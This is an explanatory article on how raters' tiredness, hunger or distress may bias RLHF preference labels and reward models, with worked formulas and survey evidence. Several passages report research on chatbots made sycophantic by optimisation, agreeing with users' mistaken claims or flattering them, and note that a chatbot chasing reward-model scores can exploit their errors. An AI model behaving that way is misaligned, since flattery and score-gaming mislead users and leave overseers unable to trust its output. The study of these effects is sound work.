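# Reward models for preferences that depend on the rater's bodily and emotional state

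## How human judgments become a reward model, and where the rater's state enters

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. Raters, also called annotators or labellers and usually paid contractors, read two or more replies to the same prompt and choose the best one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any reply, and the chatbot is then trained further to produce replies that score well. Raters may be hungry, tired, upset or cheerful while they work, and this may affect their choices. A reward model could average these effects away, correct for them, or take the rater's condition as an input, on the grounds that what a person wants changes with it.

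Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their mother died last week and that they cannot sleep. One reply is almost entirely consolation, saying how terrible the loss is and that every feeling is right. The other offers a sentence of sympathy, then gives advice about sleep, friends to call and grief counselling. A rested rater compares the two in the morning and picks the practical reply. Some days later, the same rater compares them again at the end of a shift spent reading about abuse and self-harm, and picks the consoling one. Both choices go into the training data, where they contradict each other.

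The case is invented, but it follows a hypothesis from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026). In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they propose that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate validation and delay practical advice. They acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, since most public reports of strain come from content moderation and safety labelling. The case shows how strain could change a label, but not how often it does.

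### The training pipeline

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in unusual detail. Developers start with a language model they have already trained on written examples to answer questions instead of merely continuing text, and then follow three steps.

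The first step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison, unless it is a tie, is a preference label, meaning a record that a rater chose one reply over another. The comparison dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

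To fit the reward model, the developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x. They then adjust the model until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

Finally, they optimise the chatbot. It generates replies to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a chatbot that chased its scores without limit would end up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the quantity to maximise in a form equivalent to this:

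average score r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for its replies have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The larger β is, the closer the chatbot stays to the starting model and the less it can change to raise its score. Raters take no part in this last step, so any effect their tiredness or distress had on the labels now reaches the chatbot only through the reward model, on prompts they never read.

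AI models now make many of the comparisons. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a label from an AI judge at less than a cent. Many companies still regard human labels as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have the reverse. This assumes that the rater's state mostly adds noise, but if a bad shift pushes many raters in the same direction, it biases the human data. AI judges don't get tired, but their labels may still be affected by rater state indirectly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a judge that learned to favor instant validation during its own training could pass that preference on to the next model.

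### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the formula for two replies A and B to a prompt x becomes:

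P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input here is the difference between the two scores, called the score gap.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the higher-scored reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 69% |
| 1.6 | 83% |

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 1.6 higher than B and the rater chooses A, the penalty is 0.18. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is 1.78, and training adjusts the model to narrow the gap.

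The preference probabilities depend only on the gap between two replies' scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as Lambert notes. A rater's passing condition can therefore affect preference labels only if it changes how one reply compares with another. A good mood that made a rater like every reply a little more would not change the comparisons, although it could well raise the 1-to-7 quality grades that InstructGPT's contractors gave alongside their rankings.

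The formula also includes randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) interprets it as describing a noisy or unreliable labeller whose answers vary around a single utility function. On that reading, the contradictory labels in the grief case are unremarkable. If the practical reply has a fixed advantage of 0.8, the rater will still pick the consoling one 31% of the time, and two independent judgments of the pair will differ about 43% of the time, even if nothing about the rater changes. A single reversal is therefore very weak evidence that the rater's state affected the choice.

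Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This is roughly the rate we would expect if every pair had a score gap of 1.6 and two raters chose independently, which would give 72% agreement. The agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. Lasting differences in taste between contractors, bad days and chance would all lower it.

### A score with a place for the rater's condition

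The ordinary score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response. It has no slot for the rater's morning rest or evening distress, so the reward model has to assign a single gap to the grief pair whatever the hour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write a version with the missing slot, r(x, y | s), which is the score of response y to prompt x when the rater is in state s. The Bradley-Terry formula carries over directly:

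P(rater in state s chooses A over B) = σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

A reward model without s gets the average of these probabilities over whatever states the raters happened to be in. Suppose the practical reply leads by 0.8 when the rater is rested and trails by 0.8 at the end of a bad shift. With equal numbers of labels from each state, the rater chooses it 69% of the time in one and 31% in the other, the average is 50%, and the best-fitting gap is zero. The reward model would rate the two replies as equally good, which is true of the rater in neither state. (How smaller shifts in the labels carry through to the chatbot belongs with the view that rater state is a bias.)

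If nearly all the labels come from one state, the average is close to that state's probability and the ordinary formula works again. But a workforce that is always exhausted would produce stable scores that reflect the preferences of exhausted people.

The rater's state is a kind of hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The paper writes utility as u(a, z), where a is the alternative and z is the hidden context. One of its examples is raters whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month of the year, in a dataset whose dates the model ignores. Another, probably more familiar, example is the rater's identity.

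Identity and state, however, are different kinds of missing variable. Traits such as age, political outlook and cultural background are lasting, while a state is temporary. Research on annotator disagreement has mostly dealt with traits, showing that how people label the same toxic comment varies with who they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask how one person's judgments vary from occasion to occasion. They also distinguish the state from the working conditions that may cause it, such as workload, pay and exposure to disturbing material. Two raters who work the same punishing schedule may finish it in different states.

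A rater's state may be bodily, like hunger, thirst and tiredness, or emotional, like low mood and distress. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), a study of how to pick the right person for each labelling task, models both fatigue and mood. Its simulated annotators work for two days of three periods each. Their mood can change between periods, depending on their average mood and how the day began, and their fatigue rises each time they pass a set number of annotations. These are modelling assumptions, not findings about people, but they show why a single variable for "condition" may be too crude, since fatigue in this model depends on the amount of work done and mood largely does not. The two are harder to separate in real people, who are often irritable when tired.

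The rater is usually not the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors did not write most of the prompts and could misjudge what the writer wanted. In the grief case, the user is bereaved, but the exhaustion that affects the label is that of the rater, who is at work. It isn't obvious why the rater's exhaustion should count for anything in a reply to someone else. Yet in InstructGPT's final evaluations, contractors were told to settle borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant helping with the task. That is a sensible way to make people take the user's side, but it also encourages them to consult their own wants at that moment.

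On some platforms, the rater is also the user. *Stanford AIMS Lab's Arena 140K* contains votes by people who compared two replies to prompts they had written. A grieving person who votes on such a platform is in the same state as when they asked for help, so the argument for discounting that state is much weaker.

### What preference datasets record

Whether anyone can study these effects depends on what the data contain. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets usually record the prompt, the candidate responses and the choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a number that identifies the rater. They usually lack direct measures of the rater's state, as well as the history that might substitute for those measures, such as what the rater had read earlier, how long they had been working, and when they last took a break.

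For InstructGPT, for example, contractors ranked outputs and also filled in twelve fields for each one, from overall quality to whether it gave harmful advice, all of which describe the output. Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors about the work in a voluntary, anonymous survey, and just under a third of the 19 who answered agreed that the task was repetitive. But anonymous answers to a single survey can't be matched to particular labels. To save money, the team also used only one rater for most comparisons, so those have no second judgment to compare with the first.

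Public datasets vary in how much they include beyond the comparison itself. LMSYS (2023), the organisation behind the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, published 33,000 conversations, each with the two model names, the full text, the vote, an anonymised user number, the language, moderation tags and a timestamp. An analyst could use the user number and timestamp to work out how long a person had been voting in one sitting, which is a passable proxy for tiredness but a poor one for distress. Without the voter's location, the timestamp does not show whether they were voting in the middle of the night.

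*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers raters' traits much more fully. It uses pseudonymous identifiers to link survey answers from 1,500 people to their conversations with language models, and 1,396 of them completed at least one conversation. Researchers can use these links to study whether people with different backgrounds want different things from a chatbot. Studying whether the same person wants different things when hungry or upset would require measuring that person's state for each conversation, which a one-time survey cannot do. Lambert lists a related question, how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's own preferences, among the field's open problems.

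### Four positions on the contradictory labels

There are four main views on how a developer who has both of the rater's labels on the grief pair should treat them.

The reversal may be noise, in which case the remedy is to collect more labels from more people on more days so that the fluctuations average out. It may instead be a bias that strain introduces into many raters' labels at once. The developer should then prevent it or correct for it, because extra labels from the same workforce would repeat it. A third possibility is that the rater really did want something different in the evening, and the reward model should condition on the state, using r(x, y | s) in place of r(x, y). The most sceptical view is that the rater had no settled preference between the two replies and formed one on each occasion from the circumstances of the moment.

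## The view that rater state is noise and averages out

On this view, a developer can keep both of the rater's labels on the grief pair and let labels from other people and other days outweigh any effect of the bad shift. Leaving state out also takes less work, because the developer doesn't have to ask raters how they slept.

### Occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments of the same case. Some of it lies between people, as when one judge generally gives longer sentences than another, or two underwriters price the same policy differently. Variation in one person's judgments of the same case is called occasion noise. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Expertise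 doesn't prevent occasion noise. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pathologists who assessed the same biopsy twice gave verdicts that correlated at only 0.61.

A change of verdict is noise only if the person has learned nothing in between. The Conversation describes a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another, which is noise if the analyst had no information besides the print. By the same test, the grief labels are noise, because the rater read the same prompt and the same two replies both times.

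In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explained that the mean squared error of a set of judgments equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the spread around it. Averaging n independent judgments divides the noise term by n and leaves the bias term unchanged. Suppose raters' impressions of a score gap are off by 0.2 on average, with a spread of 1. A single judgment then has a mean squared error of 1.04, nearly all of it from noise. Averaging 100 independent judgments reduces the error to 0.05, of which 0.04 comes from bias.

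The definition of noise covers only unwanted variation. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that noise is mainly a problem for organisations that want to speak with one voice. A company training one chatbot on many raters' labels is fairly close to that case, at least when it asks raters which reply is more accurate. When it asks which reply they would rather receive, it is asking about taste, and the variation is less obviously unwanted.

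### Random utility

Economists and psychologists who model choice expect people to waver. In a random utility model, an option's value to a person on a given occasion is a stable part plus a fluctuation:

value of A on this occasion = r(x, A) + e(A)

The person picks whichever option has the higher total, r + e, at that moment. Hunger, a stray memory or a misread line can all contribute to the fluctuation e. If the fluctuations are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking A over B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so an ordinary reward model already allows for raters whose choices vary.

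The size of the fluctuations also sets the unit in which the model measures scores. The difference between two fluctuations has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a score gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation. If the fluctuations doubled in size while raters' stable values stayed the same, every fitted gap would halve.

### Why fluctuations do limited damage

When labeling errors are independent, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If raters choose reply A 73% of the time in the long run, the rate in a sample of 100 labels will typically miss that figure by about 4.4 percentage points, and the rate in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.44. OpenAI collected only one rater's label for most InstructGPT comparisons, so the averaging had to happen across similar pairs. One model is fit to all the prompts, so labels on other questions about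 grief outweigh an odd label on one of them.

However, labels from the same sitting are not independent. Suppose each of 100 raters labels 100 pairs in one sitting, and being tired or alert makes a rater lean towards shorter or longer replies throughout. If this gives the errors within a sitting a correlation of 0.05, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that the 10,000 labels are only as informative as about 1,700 independent ones. Averaging still works, but it requires labels from many separate sittings.

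A comparison depends only on the difference in how much the rater likes the two replies, so a mood that raises both equally cancels out. Such a mood does shift absolute ratings. A rater might give a reply 6 out of 7 when cheerful and an equally good one 4 when miserable. But a mood that makes consolation more attractive without changing the appeal of advice will change the difference between them, and so can bias comparisons too.

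Even then, a fluctuation that is as likely to favour one reply as the other weakens the fitted preference without reversing it. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1, and the rater's state adds 1 to the gap on half of all occasions and subtracts 1 on the other half. The gap is 2 on the good occasions, when the rater chooses A 88% of the time, and 0 on the bad ones, when the choice is a coin flip. The average is 69%, whereas a steady gap of 1 would give 73%. A reward model without the state will fit the gap that corresponds to 69%, which is about 0.8. Larger swings weaken the preference further:

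| State moves the gap by | Chance of choosing A when state favours A | Chance when state favours B | Average | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.0 |
| ±1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.8 |
| ±2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| ±3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.2 |

A stays ahead however large the swing. With a true gap g and a swing d, the two choice rates are σ(g + d) and σ(g − d). The rate σ(g − d) equals 1 − σ(d − g), and g + d is greater than d − g whenever g is positive, so the two rates always add up to more than 1 and their average is above 50%. (In the grief example, the swings were centred on a gap of zero, so there was no lead to preserve.)

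Developers can easily correct for reward gaps that all shrink by the same proportion. If every gap shrank by a fifth, the developer could lower β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, by a fifth, and training would favour the same chatbot as before.

### How often raters change their answers

To measure occasion noise, researchers show raters the same item again and count how often the answers match. But repeating items may create some of the inconsistency being measured. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, warns that the extra work makes carelessness and distraction more likely and can lead tired annotators to relax their standards.

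There are few published figures for chatbot preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). This measure, directional agreement, ignores changes in strength, so moving from "much better" to "slightly better" still counts as a match.

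With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the real range is wider because the comparisons came from just ten people. A fixed score gap of 1.4 on every pair would also produce the observed rate, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Random utility theory predicts that people will reverse close choices most often, and the data weakly support this. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better", but with only 46 and 29 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. In response, the researchers tested their models only on the clear preferences.

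In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), disability organisations each chose a representative to give AI-generated images of their community an absolute rating from 1 to 5. One representative rescored a subset six months later, and the two rounds had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The quadratic weighting penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Most of the changes were of one point.

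The researchers attributed the change between rounds to finer judgment rather than random noise, because in the examples they examined, the rater had often lowered a score after noticing a detail such as an implausible guide dog. They also suggested that a lighter workload in the second round might have allowed more care, which would be an effect of rater state. One person's scores can't settle the cause, but both explanations involve a shift in one direction, which averaging the two rounds would not remove.

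People may be more consistent when they describe text than when they choose between texts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points when they saw the pair again in reverse order. Preference scores seem to be less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports large inconsistencies within the typical annotator's scores in widely used datasets, though these are between scores for similar items, not repeated scores for the same item.

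The large studies that ask people to make the same choice twice are about other subjects. For *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen surveys with 9,472 respondents, who chose between pairs of profiles describing political candidates, immigrants, housing developments and the like. In the surveys that repeated eight published studies, people shown the same pair again a few moments later made the same choice about 77% of the time. None of the respondents reported noticing the repetition. In a separate survey about candidates, with a week between the two choices, the rate was 79.5%.

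This is probably the best evidence for leaving rater state out. A few moments are too short for anyone to become hungry or exhausted, while a week leaves time for sleep, meals and moods to differ. If passing states caused much of the inconsistency, agreement should be clearly lower after a week than after a few moments, but it wasn't. The comparison is loose because the surveys used different questions, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency comes from the act of choosing.

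Clayton and colleagues also modeled how this wavering affects the results, assuming that each person has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers from the same person to the same question then agree with probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ), so an agreement rate of 75% implies that about 15% of answers are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the preferences, every measured effect shrinks by the factor 1 − 2τ, which in this case leaves about 70% of its true size. Dividing the measured effect by that factor recovers the true size. A developer could estimate τ for preference labels in the same way by re-asking a small share of comparisons.

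*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The experiments had 30 and 82 participants, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs, but only about 1% of the time on uncontroversial ones in the larger experiment. Accidental clicks don't explain the changes, because the larger experiment asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in under 2% of cases. The researchers name mood as a possible cause, but they tested only response time, the number of differences between the patients, and difficulty.

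Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. People look more consistent on this measure than on agreement between two occasions. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time.

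Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not merely random, because it was greater on pairs that participants found difficult. But they calculated difficulty from the Bradley-Terry score gap implied by each person's other choices, and people whose values never change should flip most often where the gap is small. So this finding fits the noise view quite well. (The profile surveys did not show the same pattern: Clayton and colleagues found no systematic link between how different two profiles were and how often people switched. Profiles can differ in many ways and still be a close call, which may be why.)

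Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models for one person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This is harder to explain as pure noise, because independent fluctuations would make sessions two weeks apart agree as well as sessions on consecutive days. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but it suggests some real drift.

### What the errors have to be like

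The case for averaging depends on three assumptions about how state affects the labels.

Rater state averages out only if the size of the fluctuation doesn't depend on the content raters judge. Suppose a warm reply truly beats a plain one by 1, and a precise reply beats the same plain one by 0.9. If raters' liking for warmth swings by 1 in either direction with their state while their liking for precision stays constant, a reward model trained on these comparisons will give the warm reply a lead of about 0.8 and the precise reply a lead of 0.9. It will therefore rank the precise reply above the warm one, although state has reversed neither of the original comparisons. Clayton and colleagues note a similar danger in surveys, where a difference between two groups of respondents can change sign if one group answers less reliably.

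The fluctuations must also centre on the stable value, so good and bad occasions have to balance in the data, not just in the rater's life. Labelling happens during working hours, often late in a long session. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, and thought this could reflect mental fatigue or people working out what mattered to them. If the cause is fatigue, including later sessions in the average will not cancel its effect.

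Finally, averaging works only if raters' states vary independently. If people are tired on different days for unrelated reasons, their errors may cancel out, but if a punishing schedule pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, averaging will not remove them. Test-retest agreement does not reveal this problem, because a contractor who is exhausted both times may well give the same answer twice.

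## The view that rater state is a bias to be removed

Averaging across raters fails when the same pressure acts on many of them at once, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the working conditions of AI raters may create such a pressure. They hypothesise that strained raters would favour instant validation over advice and reward replies that mirror the user's feelings. This effect would be separate from sycophancy, in which a chatbot endorses whatever the user believes, because a grieving user, for example, has stated no mistaken belief.

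Public reports of strain among content moderators and safety labellers describe high volumes, low pay, weak support and repeated exposure to violent material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways such strain could affect preference labels. Workers may rotate between safety labelling and preference ranking for the same vendor and bring the strain with them, or the preference work may include prompts about abuse and self-harm. In the first case, a rater's earlier assignments should have a delayed effect on their labels, and in the second, the labels should drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate. Public sources rarely report who moved between which tasks, so outsiders can't check for the delayed effect.

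Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define a rater state shift as a systematic, sustained change in a rater's state during annotation, shaped by working conditions and wider pressures. The shift becomes a rater state confound when the recorded label reflects that state instead of a stable judgment of the replies. A contractor who is exhausted for a month but keeps choosing the same replies as before has a rater state shift but no confound. When confounds are correlated across raters, perhaps because the raters share a vendor and a schedule, they call the result correlated rater state bias.

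The second definition assumes that raters have a stable judgment that their state can distort. People who think that what raters want really changes with their state, or that raters never had a settled preference, would dispute this.

### How a small shift reaches the chatbot

Let p0 be the chance that an unstrained rater prefers the consoling reply, δ the amount that strain adds to this chance, and f the share of labels that come from strained raters. The average label is then:

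(1 − f) × p0 + f × (p0 + δ) = p0 + f·δ

Suppose unstrained raters are evenly split, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their preference for consolation by 15 percentage points. The average preference for consolation then rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will fit a score gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

Optimisation then turns the score gap into behaviour. In theory, the ideal chatbot gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the weight on the drift penalty. An extra gap of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the consoling reply over the practical one by exp(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 if β is 0.1. A chatbot that would have written the two replies equally often will now write the consoling one 77% of the time.

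| Share of strained labels (f) | Shift (δ) | Average label | Score gap | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 15 points | 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 15 points | 57.5% | 0.30 | 21 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and δ in the first two rows as illustrations. They did not measure any rater's state, and the true values for preference work are unknown.

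*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that rescaling the scores is equivalent to changing β, so the factor of 3.3 also depends on the scores' units. Optimisation enlarges real preferences by the same rule. If unstrained raters chose the practical reply 69% of the time, its lead of 0.8 would multiply its odds by about 3,000. A shift of 3 percentage points towards consolation would reduce that to about 760, and the chatbot would still almost always give the practical reply. Strain distorts the chatbot's replies most when unstrained raters are close to indifferent.

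In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation makes a trait more common. Under light optimisation, this happens when the starting model's replies with the trait score higher on average than its replies without it. Under heavy optimisation, a few replies with extremely high scores can determine whether the trait becomes more common. The trait's frequency hardly changes if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it.

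The researchers tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the others. So a reward model that scores the better reply higher on most prompts can still make a chatbot worse on the rest.

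The reward model may exaggerate a small lean in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two replies contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, a lean about as small as the one in the strain example. Yet when the researchers built pairs that differed mainly in jargon, reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with the human majority more than half the time and favoured jargon much more often than people did. But the models favoured flattery, the trait closest to validation, about as often as people did, so the size of a lean in the labels is a poor guide to its size in the scores.

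### Shared direction and correlation

Raters who work under the same conditions can cause two separate problems.

If strain pushes affected raters towards consolation, the average in the example is 3 percentage points too high, even if each rater's strain is independent of the others'. With a million labels, the estimate would be very close to 53%, but the unstrained preference would still be 50%.

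Correlation is about whether raters err together. Suppose that in a given week one vendor's raters lean towards consolation and another's towards advice, with no overall direction. The average is right in expectation, but the labels contain less information than their number suggests, because 200 people having the same bad week are a little like one person voting many times. For N raters in equal groups of n, each giving one label, with a correlation of ρ within groups, the formula for clustered samples gives:

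effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 20.9, so the raters count as about 48 independent people. The standard error of a 50% preference rises from 1.6 points to 7.2, which is more than enough to hide a 3-point shift. Hiring more people into the same five groups barely helps, since 10,000 raters in groups of 2,000 would count as only about 50. The same 10,000 people in fifty separate groups of 200 would count as about 480. (The correlation of 0.1 is also illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has measured it directly among these raters.)

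Standard quality checks may miss a bias that raters share. Raters who are biased in the same direction tend to agree with each other, so their agreement rate looks normal. If a developer tests the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce, the model will score well partly by reproducing the bias.

### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. They contrast most of these with a simple alternative in which training makes a chatbot warmer to a similar degree on every subject.

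| Prediction | What a test requires |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference for unconditional validation rises steadily with their cumulative exposure to disturbing content | Company records of individual raters' labels and exposure |
| A chatbot's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness and weakest on neutral questions | Replies from public models |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts and least on neutral ones | Models with known differences in rater conditions |
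| On distressing prompts, affected models validate far more than they redirect the user to advice or help | Models with known differences in rater conditions |
| On borderline prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a stock refusal | Models with known differences in rater conditions |

Only the first prediction is about raters themselves, and outsiders cannot test it. Even a company would have to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in raters' tasks over the same period. The three predictions that compare models would also be hard to test without company data, because developers rarely publish the conditions under which their raters worked.

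Anyone can test the second prediction, but confirming it would be weak evidence about raters. Almost any designer would want a chatbot to be warmer to a bereaved user than to someone asking about tax forms, so a model could show this pattern even if none of its raters had been under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pattern could have other causes and that attributing it to rater state would require rater-level data or a controlled experiment.

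They have also designed a pilot study to check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. It would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, and collect five replies to each. One measure adds one to the counts of validating and redirecting sentences, then divides the first by the second. For the bereaved user, a reply with five validating sentences and no advice would score 6, and a reply with one sentence of sympathy and four of advice would score 0.4. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu's training, so the pilot could show an emotional style passing from GPT-4o to Tülu, but not what caused it.

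### Other explanations for warm, validating chatbots

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several rival explanations. Companies may want their chatbots to be emotionally engaging, features such as voice may make a model seem warmer, and users may read feelings into replies whatever the model does. System prompts and further training can also change a chatbot's manner after it has learned from the raters. Any of these could operate alongside rater strain.

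People may also like agreement when they are well rested. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this tendency in three public preference datasets. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points among the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 points among Chatbot Arena users, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly, but the pattern varied between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the difference was 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims and 14.2 points for valid factual ones.

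Chatbot Arena users vote on an open website rather than working a contractor's shift, yet they favored agreement nearly as much as the crowdworkers did. This suggests that job strain is not necessary for a preference of this size. Strain could still have an effect, because the researchers did not measure how raters felt, and agreeing with a claim is different from consoling someone.

Agreement can also increase without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose grading instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played down those values. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An auditor who finds a chatbot too validating should check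 for these causes before attributing the problem to rater fatigue.

### Preventing the shift

A remedy has to reduce f, the share of strained labels, or δ, the effect of strain on them. Breaks, shorter shifts and limits on disturbing material could reduce both. Cutting f from 20% to 10% would lower the average label from 53% to 51.5% and the odds factor from 3.3 to 1.8. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that psychological support and fair pay, besides the ethical case for them, might make the data more reliable. It is unknown how much these measures would improve preference labels, but a developer can use them without knowing which way strain pushes the labels.

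Spreading each kind of prompt across the day would probably cost less. If all the grief prompts go to an evening queue where 60% of the labels come from strained raters, the shift on those prompts is 9 points. Spreading them out to reduce that share to 20% lowers the shift to 3 points. More coding questions will then be rated in the evening, but this does little harm if strain doesn't affect how people judge code. A developer could also send raters all the distressing prompts when they start work. But the prompts may themselves cause strain, so raters who see many in a row could become strained anyway.

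To find out whether these measures are needed, the developer can log each rater's breaks and how many of their recent prompts were distressing, alongside the usual timestamps. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would see their hypothesis as supported if labels drifted with exposure after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the rating instructions, while stable labels would count against it.

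Developers can test this more directly with repeat items, by showing raters the same pairs when they are fresh and when they are strained, in random order, and comparing the choices. This measures δ, which is much easier to detect than the diluted shift f·δ in the whole dataset. Starting from an even split, about 170 independent labels in each state would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point shift. Detecting a 3-point shift would take about 4,300 in each state. Correlation between raters would raise both numbers.

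### Correcting the data or the reward

A developer who knows which labels came from strained raters can give them less weight. If each strained label counts a quarter as much as the others, their share of the total weight drops from 20% to about 6%, and the 3-point shift shrinks to 0.9. This won't work if strained raters supplied every label on grief, because there are no other labels to rely on. The developer also has to decide that the rested raters' labels are the authoritative ones.

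A developer without such records could instead correct the reward model. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on endorsing false beliefs that would stop optimisation from making a chatbot more sycophantic than its starting model, but they have not tested it in training. A similar penalty for consolation would be harder to design, because bereaved users often need consolation, and a reply that consoles too much endorses no false belief by which the developer could identify it.

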